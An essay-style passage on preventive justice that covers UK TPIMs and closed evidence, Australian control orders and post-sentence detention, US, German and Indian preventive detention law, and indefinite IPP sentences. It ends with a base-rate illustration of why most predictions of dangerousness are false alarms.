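Answering a secret allegation can be harder for a suspect than living with a curfew. At a TPIM review, the judge can consider closed material, which is evidence the suspect does not see. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees this material and argues on the suspect's behalf, but after reading it can't discuss the case with the suspect without permission. For example, if the material includes a claim that the suspect met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 May, the advocate may be unable to ask him where he was that day.

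In *A v United Kingdom*, the Strasbourg court accepted that a state may keep some evidence secret if the person knows enough to give his advocate useful instructions. Some of the Belmarsh detainees knew enough because the government had told them of particular meetings and purchases, but others did not. The government accused two of the others of raising money for terrorism and showed them evidence of large sums passing through a bank account, but it kept secret the crucial evidence that was supposed to connect the money with terrorism.

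Four months later, nine Law Lords applied the same rule to control orders in *AF (No 3)* (2009). They held unanimously that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to instruct his advocate effectively, however strong the secret evidence is. If the government won't disclose that much, a court can't uphold the order.

Lord Hoffmann thought the European Court of Human Rights was wrong, but accepted that Britain was bound to follow its ruling. In his view, a fair hearing does not always require disclosure, and the state should not have to choose between exposing an informant and leaving a dangerous man unrestrained. Secret evidence will sometimes seem too strong to answer, but the other judges gave more weight to the risk that it seems so only because nobody has answered it. A witness may have lied, or confused two men with the same name, and often only the suspect can point this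 out.

After the ruling, the Home Secretary gave up some orders, including AF's, to avoid disclosing more, as Lord Hoffmann had predicted. But the rule requires disclosure only of the allegations, and leaves the sources and much of the evidence secret. A suspect told that he "attended training in Pakistan in 2008" can produce a work record to show he was elsewhere without learning who accused him.

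The Supreme Court has since limited the rule. In *Tariq* (2011), it held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to the same minimum disclosure in his discrimination claim, because his liberty was not at stake. In 2013 Parliament allowed closed hearings in ordinary civil claims that involve national security, so the government can now use secret evidence to defend itself against claims for damages as well as to restrain suspected terrorists.

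A suspect also needs a lawyer of his own. Hall recommended that ministers make no more TPIMs until they could confirm that every subject without private means would get legal funding for his review. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* records that the government rejected this in December 2025. Northern Ireland has no central secure premises where special advocates can store and read secret material, so it is unclear how a TPIM review would work there, though nobody living there has ever been under a TPIM.

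### The Australian challenge

Australia has no national bill of rights, so its first important case was about whether judges should be making control orders at all. Jack Thomas had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan in 2001. In August 2006 an appeal court overturned his convictions for receiving money from al-Qaeda and for a passport offence, because his confession in Pakistan had not been voluntary. Days later, a federal magistrate made an interim control order against him. It imposed a curfew from midnight to 5 a.m., required him to report to the police three times a week and banned him from contacting certain people, including Osama bin Laden.

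Under the Australian constitution, federal courts may exercise only judicial power. Thomas argued that deciding who might be dangerous, and what would protect the public, was a job for the government. In *Thomas v Mowbray* (2007), the High Court rejected this argument by five votes to two. The majority pointed out that courts had long restrained people who had committed no crime, by binding them over to keep the peace or ordering them to stay away from a partner they had threatened. The dissenters thought that the new test, whether an order was reasonably necessary to protect the public from a terrorist act, gave courts no real legal standard. Justice Hayne objected that a judge could apply it only by relying on whatever the intelligence agencies chose to supply.

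Control orders resemble older preventive orders more in principle than in how courts decide them. A magistrate deciding whether to bind over a violent husband can ask his wife what he said to her, while a judge deciding whether a man's training five years ago makes him a danger today has much less evidence. Still, it is hard to see why Thomas would have been better off if a minister had made the decision, as happens in Britain. Australian police must also prove their grounds on the balance of probabilities, a higher standard than Britain requires for a TPIM.

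### Few orders, some escapes

Although these powers have produced a great deal of law, governments rarely use them. Successive Home Secretaries put 52 people under control orders between 2005 and 2011, with 16 in force in December 2006. TPIMs have become rarer still. The Home Office's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 March 2024 to 31 May 2024)* (2024) shows one in force on 31 May 2024. Most recently, the security minister, Jarvis (2026), reported in *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* that two were in force on 30 November 2025, both on British citizens. During those three months, the government relocated one suspect, and a court sentenced a suspect to 15 months in prison after he admitted four breaches.

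In December 2023, Britain also brought into force an equivalent measure for people working for hostile states. Ministers had not used it by the spring of 2026, according to the Home Office's *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2026).

Seven of the 52 people under control orders absconded. By October 2006 two were missing, and the authorities had kept both escapes from the public. Two more suspects absconded while under TPIMs. Ministers had moved Ibrahim Magag out of London under his earlier control order but allowed him back under his TPIM, and in December 2012 he disappeared in a taxi. In November 2013 Mohammed Ahmed Mohamed walked out of a London mosque disguised in a burqa. Their escapes were one reason Parliament brought back the power to relocate suspects.

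No one can say how many attacks the orders prevented, because no one knows what the people under them would have done otherwise. Tags and curfews are poorly suited to would-be suicide bombers, because a five-year sentence for breach can't deter them. The orders make more sense against recruiters, fundraisers and people who want to travel to a war, because they depend on meetings, bank accounts and passports.

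Ken Macdonald, a former head of the prosecution service who oversaw the review before the 2011 reform, concluded that control orders hindered prosecution. A suspect who can't meet or call anyone creates little new evidence. The government now prefers a trial where one is possible. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) calls conviction "one of the most effective tools we have". This preference and broad offences such as preparing terrorist acts probably explain much of the fall in the number of orders.

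### Orders for children

While TPIMs have become rare, Britain and Australia have been extending similar powers to young people. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 created the youth diversion order, which Hall had recommended as an alternative to prosecuting teenagers for offences such as possessing a terrorist manual.

Under the scheme ministers put to Parliament, the police apply to a court, usually a youth court, for an order against someone aged between 10 and 21. The court must find on the balance of probabilities that he has committed a terrorism offence or done something likely to help someone commit one, and it must consider the order necessary to protect the public from terrorism or other serious harm. It can then, for example, restrict his internet use or his contacts and require him to attend appointments with a mentor. An order lasts up to a year, though a court can extend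 it. Breaching an order is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years.

A child therefore gets better protection in one respect than an adult under a TPIM, because a court makes the decision and on a higher standard of proof. But the test includes conduct that merely makes an offence easier, whatever the child intended. Whether the order diverts children from the criminal courts will depend on how the police use it. It spares a 14-year-old a terrorism conviction if the police would otherwise have charged him, but if they would otherwise have talked to his parents, it subjects him to rules that he can go to custody for breaking.

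Ministers justified the order by the growing number of young people arrested over terrorism. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released* reports 39 arrests of people aged 17 or under in 2025 and 40 in 2024, excluding arrests connected with the banned protest group Palestine Action. The number was steady between those two years, but police made about 250 arrests each year, roughly one in six of them of children.

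Australia has gone further. An earlier change lowered the minimum age for a full control order from 16 to 14, as SBS reported in *Senate passes bill lowering control order age to 14*. Until this year, a confirmed order against anyone aged 14 to 17 could last only three months. The government's 2026 bill removed that cap, so the adult maximum of 12 months applies. Courts must still treat the young person's best interests as a primary consideration and can choose a shorter period.

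### Expiry dates

That change was part of a bill to stop Australia's main counter-terrorism powers from lapsing. Parliament introduced control orders in 2005 with an expiry date, or sunset clause, and has postponed that date each time it came close. It last did so in 2023, when the Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence and Security Committee supports AFP counter-terrorism powers Bill* (2023) announced the committee's support for three more years. The powers were due to end on 7 December 2026.

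The Australian government introduced the Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026 on 12 August. The bill extends counter-terrorism powers to 7 December 2029, including control orders, short-term detention to prevent an attack, orders against offenders who have finished their sentences and emergency police searches. On 20 November, Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of "Fascist-Ready" Counterterrorism Laws* (2026) reported that the government had passed another counter-terrorism bill, adding to more than 100 such laws since September 2001. This was very probably the same bill, because the powers were due to expire 17 days later.

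As well as changing the date, the bill would make control orders the "primary Commonwealth mechanism" for managing serious terrorist offenders in the community, according to *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws* (Rowland and Burke, 2026). Under the existing law, the police minister could ask a court for an extended supervision order lasting up to three years when such an offender left prison. Under the bill, a court would consider one only if the minister had asked for continued detention and failed to meet the test for it. Police would also be able to get surveillance warrants while an offender was still in custody, to help them decide whether to seek a control order. Control orders began as a way to restrain people the state could not convict, but would become the usual way to restrain serious terrorist offenders after they had served their sentences.

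Opposition MPs supported the powers but complained about the timing. Leeser (2026), in *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, pointed out that the government had known the deadline since 2023. In March of that year it had also received a report on post-sentence orders from the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, Australia's equivalent of Hall. It published its response more than three years later, on the day it introduced the bill. The parliamentary committee then had until 6 October, less than eight weeks, to hold an inquiry. Wallace (2026), the committee's deputy chair, said in *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* that the government often left outsiders too little time to comment.

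Both men also said that the powers must not lapse, and their party did not oppose the bill in the House. A sunset clause is supposed to make the government justify a power again. But when the government introduces the bill late, the clause puts pressure on MPs, because those who want more time must risk leaving the police without the power. Few will take that risk eleven months after gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi.

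The British Parliament had to renew control orders every year, and always did until it repealed them after a change of government. Ministers must now ask Parliament every five years to continue TPIMs, and the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) lists a draft order to continue them again. Some temporary powers become permanent. Since 2003, Australia's intelligence agency has been able to compel people to answer questions, always under expiry clauses. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (2026) noted this in its report on a bill to remove those clauses. The Senate passed the bill on 20 August, according to The Echo's *The law of silence* (2026).

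Renewal debates can improve a law even if they never end it, because ministers need a bill to renew the law and MPs can amend that bill. For example, the committee's report on the questioning powers made four recommendations for stronger safeguards. But MPs can only amend a bill well if they know how the power has worked, and most of the evidence is secret.

### Independent reviewers

Britain and Australia each appoint a senior lawyer who can see the secret evidence and report on it in public. The British reviewer has influenced TPIMs. In 2014 David Anderson, then the reviewer, recommended that the government regain the power to relocate suspects and that the standard of proof rise to the balance of probabilities, and Parliament made both changes. In 2020 ministers proposed a return to reasonable suspicion, with no limit on how long an order could last. Hall, who was by then the reviewer,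 said publicly that he saw no operational case for lowering the standard. After resistance in the Lords, the government settled for reasonable belief and a five-year limit.

But a reviewer can only recommend changes, and governments accept some more readily than others. Ministers accepted seven of the ten recommendations in Hall's report on 2023 and partly accepted two. They rejected his call to stop making TPIMs until suspects had legal funding, the only recommendation that would have suspended a power. In Australia, the first monitor, Bret Walker, recommended in 2012 that Parliament repeal control orders for people without a terrorism conviction. Only two people had been under a control order by then. Parliament extended the power two years later, amid alarm about Australians fighting in Syria.

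The reports also arrive late. Hall's review of 2024 reached Parliament on 29 April 2026, as Mahmood (2026) announced in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*. On 16 November, the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) announced the appointment of Hall's successor, Rupert Jones, a former judge. Jones will cover powers against hostile states as well as terrorism.

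Expiry dates and reviewers would work better if Parliament linked them. It could require the reviewer to report on a power at least 18 months before it lapses, and ministers to respond within six months. MPs would then have at least a year to consider the evidence and draft changes, and a government that missed the deadline would find it harder to blame MPs for any gap in powers.

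## Preventive detention

The Home Secretary lost *JJ*, the case about 18-hour curfews, because he had no power to detain anyone. Other laws let the state detain people before trial, after they have served a sentence, or without charge.

Detention before trial is by far the most common form of preventive detention in Britain. On 30 June 2026, 10,242 people were awaiting trial in the prisons of England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). Courts hold some of them because they might flee or frighten a witness, and others because they might commit a crime.

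| Power | Who decides | What they must find | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial detention (US federal courts) | Judge | Clear and convincing evidence that no bail conditions would keep others safe | Until the trial ends |
| Commitment of sex offenders (Kansas) | Judge or jury | Beyond reasonable doubt, a mental abnormality that makes new offences likely | No limit, with yearly reviews |
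| Security detention (Germany) | Criminal court | A danger of serious crimes, after hearing an expert | No limit, with yearly reviews |
| Continuing detention (Australia) | State supreme court | A high degree of probability that the risk of a serious terrorism offence is unacceptable | 3 years, renewable |
| Imprisonment for public protection (England and Wales, 2005–2012) | Trial judge | A significant risk of serious harm | Until the Parole Board agrees to release |
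| National Security Act (India) | Official, then an advisory board | The official's own satisfaction that detention is necessary | 12 months |

### Before trial

Bail in American courts traditionally served to bring the accused back for trial. Since the Bail Reform Act of 1984, federal judges must also detain a defendant before trial if prosecutors show that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. Prosecutors can ask for detention on this ground only in certain cases, such as those involving violence, serious drug crimes or a possible life sentence. The defendant can have a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The judge must give written reasons for detention, and a higher court can review the decision immediately.

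Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro challenged the law after their arrest in March 1986. Prosecutors called Salerno the boss of the Genovese crime family and Cafaro one of its captains, and said two witnesses would link Salerno to murder conspiracies. Cafaro dismissed the wiretap recordings as "tough talk". The trial judge detained both men, reasoning that a criminal business needs its managers every day and that this one's regular activities included murder. An appeal court then ruled that the Constitution did not allow the government to take away all of a person's liberty only to prevent future crimes.

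The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *United States v Salerno* (1987). Chief Justice Rehnquist decided that the detention was regulation rather than punishment, which the government may not impose before a conviction. Congress wanted to prevent crime by people on bail, and he did not think detention excessive for that purpose. The law covered only serious charges, required a prompt hearing, limited the wait for trial and kept detainees apart from convicts where practicable. He then weighed public safety against the defendants' liberty. The court had already let governments detain enemy aliens in wartime, dangerous people with mental illnesses, and juveniles awaiting trial, so he saw no absolute rule against detaining people without a conviction.

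In United States v. Salerno (1987), Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial a "carefully limited exception". The ruling left open how long detention could last before it became punishment. By the late 2010s, federal judges were detaining well over half of all defendants before trial, on one ground or another.

Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the distinction between regulation and punishment proved nothing. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, often at night, and putting all of them under a curfew from dusk to dawn. Congress would not mean to punish them, and public safety is a legitimate aim, so on Rehnquist's reasoning the curfew would be regulation. Rehnquist could reply that the curfew would fail when a court weighed it against liberty, because it would restrain millions of people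 without evidence about any of them. That is a good answer, but it depends entirely on the weighing and not on whether the curfew is called regulation.

Marshall's point about acquittals is harder to answer. If a jury acquits a detained defendant, the government must release him, even if the evidence that he is dangerous is as strong as it was the day before. The detention must therefore depend on the charge, and the presumption of innocence is supposed to stop a charge from counting against anyone. Justice Stevens argued in a separate dissent that a danger immediate enough to justify emergency detention should justify it whether or not prosecutors have charged the person with another offense.

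The majority's best defence is that the charge limits the power to detain. Prosecutors need probable cause to believe that the defendant has already committed a serious crime, and the trial sets an end date for the detention. Neither limit helps a judge identify who is dangerous, but together they stop officials from searching the whole population for people to detain.

Predicting danger was not easy even in this case. A judge found in 1986 that no conditions could make Cafaro's release safe. By October of that year Cafaro had secretly become an informant, and the government agreed to release him on a $1 million bond.

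### The American test for punishment

American courts ask similar questions about many measures besides bail. They look first at whether the legislature meant to punish. If it did not, they ask whether the measure is nevertheless so punitive in purpose or effect that they should disregard its civil label. For this they use seven questions from *Kennedy v Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), a case about stripping draft evaders of their citizenship:

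- Does the measure restrain the person?
- Have people historically regarded it as punishment?
- Does it apply only to someone with a guilty state of mind?
- Does it serve retribution or deterrence?
- Is the conduct that triggers it already a crime?
- Does it have another purpose, to which it is rationally connected?
- Is it excessive for that purpose?

The Supreme Court has never said how much each question counts, and it demands "the clearest proof" from anyone who challenges a civil label. The last two questions usually matter most, and a legislature can answer the sixth by pointing to public safety. Detention can therefore pass the test even though it plainly restrains people and prison is the standard modern punishment.

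If a measure counts as punishment, the person gets a criminal trial, and the state cannot punish him twice for the same crime or apply a new penalty to an old offence. He has none of these protections if the measure is civil, which is why Steiker complained that both sides argue about the label.

### Detaining people who have served their sentences

Leroy Hendricks began abusing children in the 1950s. By 1994, he had served almost ten years for molesting two 13-year-old boys and was about to move to a halfway house. Kansas had just passed a law that allowed it to detain him instead. According to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the law covered people with a "mental abnormality" or a "personality disorder" that made them likely to commit predatory sexual violence. Hendricks testified that only his death would guarantee that he never abused another child, and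 a jury found that he met the law's test.

Justice Thomas, writing for five of the nine US Supreme Court justices, held that this was not punishment. He reasoned that Kansas was not seeking retribution, because it used the old crime only as evidence and could also detain people whom no court had convicted. He found that it was not trying to deter anyone either, since the threat of detention would have little effect on people who couldn't control themselves. The state also had to review each case every year and release anyone who was no longer dangerous.

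Justice Breyer argued in dissent that a state mainly interested in treating Hendricks would not have waited until his sentence ran out. Kansas had given him no treatment during his ten years in prison and hardly any afterwards.

The majority in *Kansas v. Hendricks* did not allow detention for dangerousness alone. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the US Supreme Court had ruled that a state could not keep a man who had recovered his sanity in a psychiatric hospital just because he might be violent. Kansas could detain Hendricks because his abnormality made it hard for him to control himself. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), seven justices agreed that a state must prove "serious difficulty" in controlling behaviour, though not a total lack of control. This requirement is meant to stop states from using civil detention on ordinary repeat offenders.

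Requiring proof that a man has a "mental abnormality" and cannot control himself is a weak limit on who can be detained. "Mental abnormality" is a legislature's phrase, not a medical diagnosis. The main evidence that he cannot control himself is often that he keeps offending, which does not clearly separate him from an ordinary repeat offender, such as a burglar with twenty convictions.

About twenty states now have such laws. Minnesota's programme began in 1994, and by 2015 it held around 700 people and had never fully discharged anyone. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional that year, but an appeal court reversed the decision. In *Seling v Young* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a detainee could not have a civil law treated as punitive by showing that the state ran his own detention centre like a prison.

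### Germany and the duty to make detention different

European judges give much more weight to those conditions. Germany's Nazi government introduced security detention for habitual criminals in 1933, and the post-war republic kept it. A criminal court can order it alongside a prison sentence, to begin when the sentence ends.

In 1986 a German court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by security detention. A first period of security detention was then limited to ten years. Parliament abolished that limit in 1998 and applied the change to people already in detention, so M. stayed in detention after his ten years ran out in 2001. The Constitutional Court upheld this in 2004, reasoning that security detention was a preventive measure and so the constitution's absolute ban on retroactive punishment did not apply.

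The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *M. v Germany* (2009). Article 7 of the Convention forbids states to impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the crime, and the court decides for itself what counts as a penalty. It found that criminal courts ordered security detention only after a conviction, and that detainees lived in ordinary prisons with a few small privileges, such as wearing their own clothes, and got little therapy to help them qualify for release. Because the detention had no end date, it was among the harshest measures in German criminal law. The court held that security detention was a penalty and that Germany had increased it retroactively.

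In 2011 the German Constitutional Court struck down all the rules on security detention and gave Parliament two years to replace them. It still did not call the detention a penalty, but it held that detainees must live in clearly different conditions from prisoners because they are detained to protect the public, not to punish guilt. The court required the state to start treatment during the prison sentence, so that detention becomes a last resort. The state must also give detainees individual plans, house them apart from prisoners, help them use their legal rights, and have a court review each case at least once a year. Several German states built new units with larger rooms and more therapists.

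These changes persuaded the Strasbourg court. Daniel Ilnseher murdered a woman who was jogging when he was 19, and in 1999 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, the maximum for a young offender. Courts could not order security detention for someone sentenced as a juvenile until a 2008 law allowed it, just before he was due for release. He was eventually moved to a new detention centre. In *Ilnseher v Germany* (2018), the Grand Chamber, the court's senior panel, accepted his detention there. Judges found that he had a mental disorder, sexual sadism, and that the centre was treating him for it. His detention was therefore no longer a penalty, and Article 7 no longer applied.

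The label thus determines whether a new law can be used to detain people who offended before it was passed. Kansas could use its 1994 law against a man who had committed his crimes years earlier because the court called the law civil. Germany could not keep M. in detention under its 1998 law, but it could keep Ilnseher under a law passed eleven years after his crime. All three men had lost the prospect of leaving prison on a date that the law had fixed when they offended.

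The German approach since 2011 handles this better than an all-or-nothing label. The Constitutional Court treats security detention as preventive but gives the detainee's expectation of release almost as much protection as the ban on retroactive punishment would. Under its interim rules, the state could override that expectation only if the detainee had a mental disorder and posed a high risk of committing the gravest violent or sexual crimes. Critics of *Ilnseher* object that better rooms and a diagnosis cannot turn a penalty into something else. They are right that the applicant was still locked up, but the ruling, unlike *Seling*, gives states a reason to provide the rooms and the therapy.

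### Australia's terrorism offenders

Abdul Nacer Benbrika led a terrorist group in Melbourne and served 15 years in prison. In December 2020, after his sentence ended, a court detained him for another three years under a law Parliament passed in 2016, long after his crimes. Australia's constitution does not forbid retroactive penalties, so he instead challenged the court's power to detain him. Under an established rule, the state can normally detain a citizen only as part of judging and punishing criminal guilt.

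In *Minister for Home Affairs v Benbrika* (2021), the High Court rejected Benbrika's argument by five votes to two. The majority said that the rule already had exceptions for people with mental illnesses or infectious diseases, and that protecting the public from terrorism justified another. Australian law does not require a detainee to have a mental abnormality. Justice Gageler objected that a judge could order detention to prevent offences such as belonging to a terrorist organisation. Membership is an offence because of what it might lead to, so the state could detain someone to prevent conduct that might never have harmed anyone.

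The government had also cancelled Benbrika's citizenship. The High Court struck that down in 2023 because it was punishment, which only a court could impose. The law therefore treated the loss of his citizenship as punishment, but not his three extra years in prison. The rulings can be reconciled, since a judge had ordered the detention based on future risk, while a minister had cancelled the citizenship because of past disloyalty.

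The UN Human Rights Committee took a less favourable view. In 2010 it considered an older Queensland law on sex offenders, which kept a man in the same prison under the same regime after his sentence ended. It found that this was a new punishment without a new crime, and that it was retroactive. In his 2023 report, Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, Grant Donaldson, recommended abolishing continuing detention for terrorism offenders, but the 2026 bill keeps it.

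### Imprisonment for public protection

Under these laws, whether someone is dangerous is decided or reviewed when his sentence is about to end. England and Wales tried deciding it at the start of the sentence, which requires the kind of long-range guess that Robinson warned about.

From April 2005, judges had to consider imprisonment for public protection, or IPP, whenever they sentenced someone for a serious violent or sexual crime. If there was a significant risk that the offender would commit another such crime and seriously harm someone, the judge had to impose an IPP, unless the case called for a life sentence. If the offender already had a similar conviction, the judge had to assume that the risk existed unless that would be unreasonable. The judge then set a minimum term, known as the tariff, which was usually half the ordinary sentence. After that, the prisoner stayed in prison until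 the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. Once released, he remained on licence, so the authorities could send him back to prison for breaking his conditions. He had to wait ten years before he could ask to end the licence.

The list of qualifying crimes was long and included robbery, so judges imposed many IPPs with tariffs of less than two years. The Home Office had expected about 900 prisoners. Courts imposed 8,711 IPPs, counting the version for children, according to *Terminating your IPP licence* (2026), a guide from the Howard League, a penal reform charity. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) shows that the number of IPP prisoners who had never been released rose from 24 in June 2005 to 6,078 in June 2012.

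To persuade the Parole Board to release him, a prisoner usually had to complete courses meant to reduce his risk, but prisons had too few places on them. In *James, Wells and Lee v United Kingdom* (2012), three men had passed their tariffs (minimum terms) while waiting for courses or for a transfer to a prison that ran them. The European Court of Human Rights held that this made their detention arbitrary, because a state that detains someone until he becomes safer has to give him a real chance to do so.

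In 2008 Parliament gave judges more discretion over imposing imprisonment for public protection, an indefinite sentence, and generally required a minimum term of at least two years. It abolished the sentence in 2012, but only for people not yet convicted. A man who committed a robbery in 2006 could therefore remain in prison indefinitely for a crime that would have brought him a fixed term if he had been convicted in 2013.

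On 30 September 2026, 832 people serving sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) had never been released, according to the Ministry of Justice. Three months earlier, another 1,415 were in prison after being recalled. Among the never-released prisoners who had served their tariffs, or minimum terms, about eight in ten were at least ten years past them. The Independent reports that some have served up to 22 times their original term.

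In the year to March 2025, 26% of recalls were associated with a charge of a further offence, according to a minister's letter published by UK Parliament. Other people are recalled for reasons such as missing appointments or losing touch with their probation officers. The letter also says that 233 people on IPPs were in secure hospitals at the end of 2024.

At least 94 IPP prisoners have killed themselves in custody, according to Briefly's *Ten more years of injustice*, a digest of press reporting. The sentence can also make release harder to earn. A prisoner who has lost hope may harm himself, refuse courses or quarrel with staff, and the Parole Board may reasonably conclude that he is not ready to leave.

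Some IPP sentences were unlawful from the start. *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) describes Niki Haycock, who received an IPP in April 2006 for offences the law did not cover. Apart from about three months on licence, he stayed in prison until the Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026, nearly 18 years later than he could have expected under a correct sentence. Many others were also seeking a review. *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year* (The Justice Gap) reports that by late September the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice had sent 25 IPP cases to the court that year.

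Recent reforms have done more for people outside prison than for those inside. The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 cut the wait for a licence review from ten years to three. If the Parole Board does not end the licence then, it ends automatically after two more years without a recall. Timpson (2026), in *Correspondence from Lord Timpson, Minister for Prisons, Probation and Reducing Reoffending*, reported that 1,742 people's licences had ended automatically. The Sentencing Act 2026 offers what a minister called "a faster and safe route" to the end of the sentence (Westminster Brief, *Sentencing Bill*). But the licence period begins only when the prisoner is released. The Parole Board can now also release someone without a licence, but this had led to only six releases by 22 May 2026 (Prison Reform Trust, *IPP sentences a legal perspective on stain removal*).

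The number of people who have never been released fell by 12% in the year to June 2026. If it keeps falling at that rate, about 520 will be left in March 2030. That matches the government's projection of at least 520, which The Independent obtained through a freedom of information request and reported in *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail*.

The House of Commons Justice Committee proposed resentencing everyone in 2022 as a quicker solution. UN experts called for the same in July 2026, according to Morning Star's *UN urges British government to ‘eradicate the stain’ of preventative detentions*. Successive governments refused, because resentencing would free people whom the Parole Board had recently judged unsafe. The worry is reasonable, because after so many years the people still inside are mostly those whom the Board has repeatedly turned down,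 and 42% of those who had never been released by June 2025 were in prison for sexual offences. But the state releases men serving fixed terms for the same crimes when those terms end, even if some of them are just as dangerous. It is hard to justify holding one group to a stricter test because of the year they were sentenced.

The government has now accepted that argument, at least in principle. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) announced on 30 August that Andy Burnham would end the "injustice" of IPP sentences during this Parliament, which can last until 2029. News International's *Andy Burnham vows to end indefinite IPP prison sentences* (2026) reports that he has committed to legislation. In the announcement, the government promised cross-party work and a balance between fairness and public safety, but did not explain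 whether courts would resentence prisoners or the Parole Board would set their release dates.

### Detention without charge in Europe

Everyone with an IPP had at least been convicted of a crime. Article 5 of the European Convention leaves very little room to detain people whom the state has not even charged. It lists the only permitted grounds for taking away someone's liberty:

- a sentence after conviction by a court
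- failure to obey a court order or to fulfil a specific legal duty
- reasonable suspicion of a crime, or a need to prevent one
- the supervised education of a minor, or bringing a minor before the authorities
- infectious disease, mental disorder, addiction or vagrancy
- preventing illegal entry, or arranging deportation or extradition

The Strasbourg court has interpreted the need to prevent a crime narrowly as a ground for detention. In its first judgment on the merits of a case, *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), it held that this ground did not allow Ireland to intern a suspected IRA member for five months without bringing him before a judge. Ireland won only because it had derogated during an emergency. Britain later derogated too, for the Belmarsh detentions.

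*S., V. and A. v Denmark* (2018) shows that police may still detain people briefly to prevent violence. In October 2009, Danish police expected football hooligans to fight in Copenhagen around a Denmark-Sweden match. Officers talked to the fans first and tried to detain only the ringleaders. They held three men for more than seven hours without charging them, and released them once the city was calm. An earlier ruling, *Ostendorf v Germany* (2013), had suggested that police could use the preventive ground only if they meant to bring the person before a court. The Grand Chamber dropped that requirement for short detentions because it would have made police hold people longer just to bring them before a court.

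The court also required the police to be able to point to a specific offence, with a likely place, time and victims. The offence must be serious, with a danger to people or of major damage to property. Milder measures must be inadequate, and the police must release the person as soon as the risk has passed, which should normally take "hours rather than days". The three men lost their case. These conditions suit a brawl that will be over by midnight much better than a plot that may take months. For such a plot, a European state must either bring charges or use something milder than detention.

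### India's constitutional power

India's constitution allows far longer detention without charge, and does so in its chapter on fundamental rights. Article 22 gives anyone under arrest the right to know why, to consult a lawyer and to see a magistrate within 24 hours. It then denies these rights to people held under a law on preventive detention, who get weaker protections. Officials must tell the detainee the grounds for his detention as soon as possible and let him make a written appeal, known as a representation, though they can withhold facts if disclosure would harm the public interest. They cannot hold him for more than three months unless an advisory board finds sufficient cause. Each board member must be a current or former High Court judge, or be qualified to become one.

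The best-known law of this kind is the National Security Act 1980. A senior local official, such as a district magistrate, can order a person's detention to protect national security, public order or essential supplies. The state government must approve the order within 12 days and refer it to the board within three weeks, and the board must report within seven weeks of the detention. The board meets in private, and the detainee has no right to a lawyer. If it finds no sufficient cause, the government must release the detainee. Otherwise the government can hold him for up to a year.

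An Indian detainee facing a year in prison may have to argue his own case, whereas a British suspect has a special advocate and a High Court judge's review even for a curfew under a terrorism prevention and investigation measure (TPIM).

Indian courts check whether the official considered the proper questions and followed the procedure, but not normally whether he was right about the danger. They enforce the procedure strictly. In *Jaseela Shaji v Union of India* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court quashed a detention after prison staff had sent the detainee's representation by ordinary post and it went astray. This approach can free a dangerous detainee because of a clerical error, and it gives little protection to a harmless one if officials followed the procedure.

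The Supreme Court has also tried to confine the power to threats to "public order", which means the life of a community and not just the safety of one victim. In *Nenavath Bujji v Telangana* (2024), it quashed the detention of a man accused of snatching gold chains, and told advisory boards to examine cases properly instead of routinely approving them. In *Dhanya M. v Kerala* (2025), it freed a moneylender who was on bail in several cases. The court said the state should have asked a judge to cancel his bail if it thought he was breaking the conditions. The court has often had to repeat these points, which suggests that local officials still find detention easier than prosecution.

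India's official figures on preventive detention are hard to interpret because they differ so widely. The National Crime Records Bureau counted 3,470 preventive detainees in prison at the end of 2021 and 4,324 at the end of 2022, when there were about 573,000 prisoners in total. But its crime statistics record more than 110,000 preventive detentions during 2021, with over 24,000 people still detained at the end of that year. The larger figures probably include people whom the police held under ordinary powers to prevent a breach of the peace. Only 483 of the detentions in 2021 were under the National Security Act, and most of the others received much less attention from national politicians and the press.

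Parliament voted in 1978 to strengthen Article 22, after Indira Gandhi's government had detained many of its opponents during the Emergency. The amendment would have cut the time a person could be held without a board's approval from three months to two, and required a serving High Court judge to chair each board. No government has brought that part of the amendment into force.

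## Predicting who is dangerous

A judge who refuses bail, a parole board that keeps a man in prison and an Indian official who signs a detention order are all predicting what someone will do. They will sometimes be wrong, and how often depends partly on their skill and partly on how rare the danger is. When the danger is very rare, even an excellent test is wrong about nearly everyone it identifies as dangerous.

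### Why most alarms are false

Three figures describe the accuracy of a test for dangerousness. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous people it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless people it flags. Its predictive value is the share of flagged people who are dangerous. Someone facing detention because the test flagged him should care most about predictive value, because it is the chance that officials are right to consider him dangerous.

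Suppose an online service has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The base rate, or share of users who are planners, is one in 10 million. A detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

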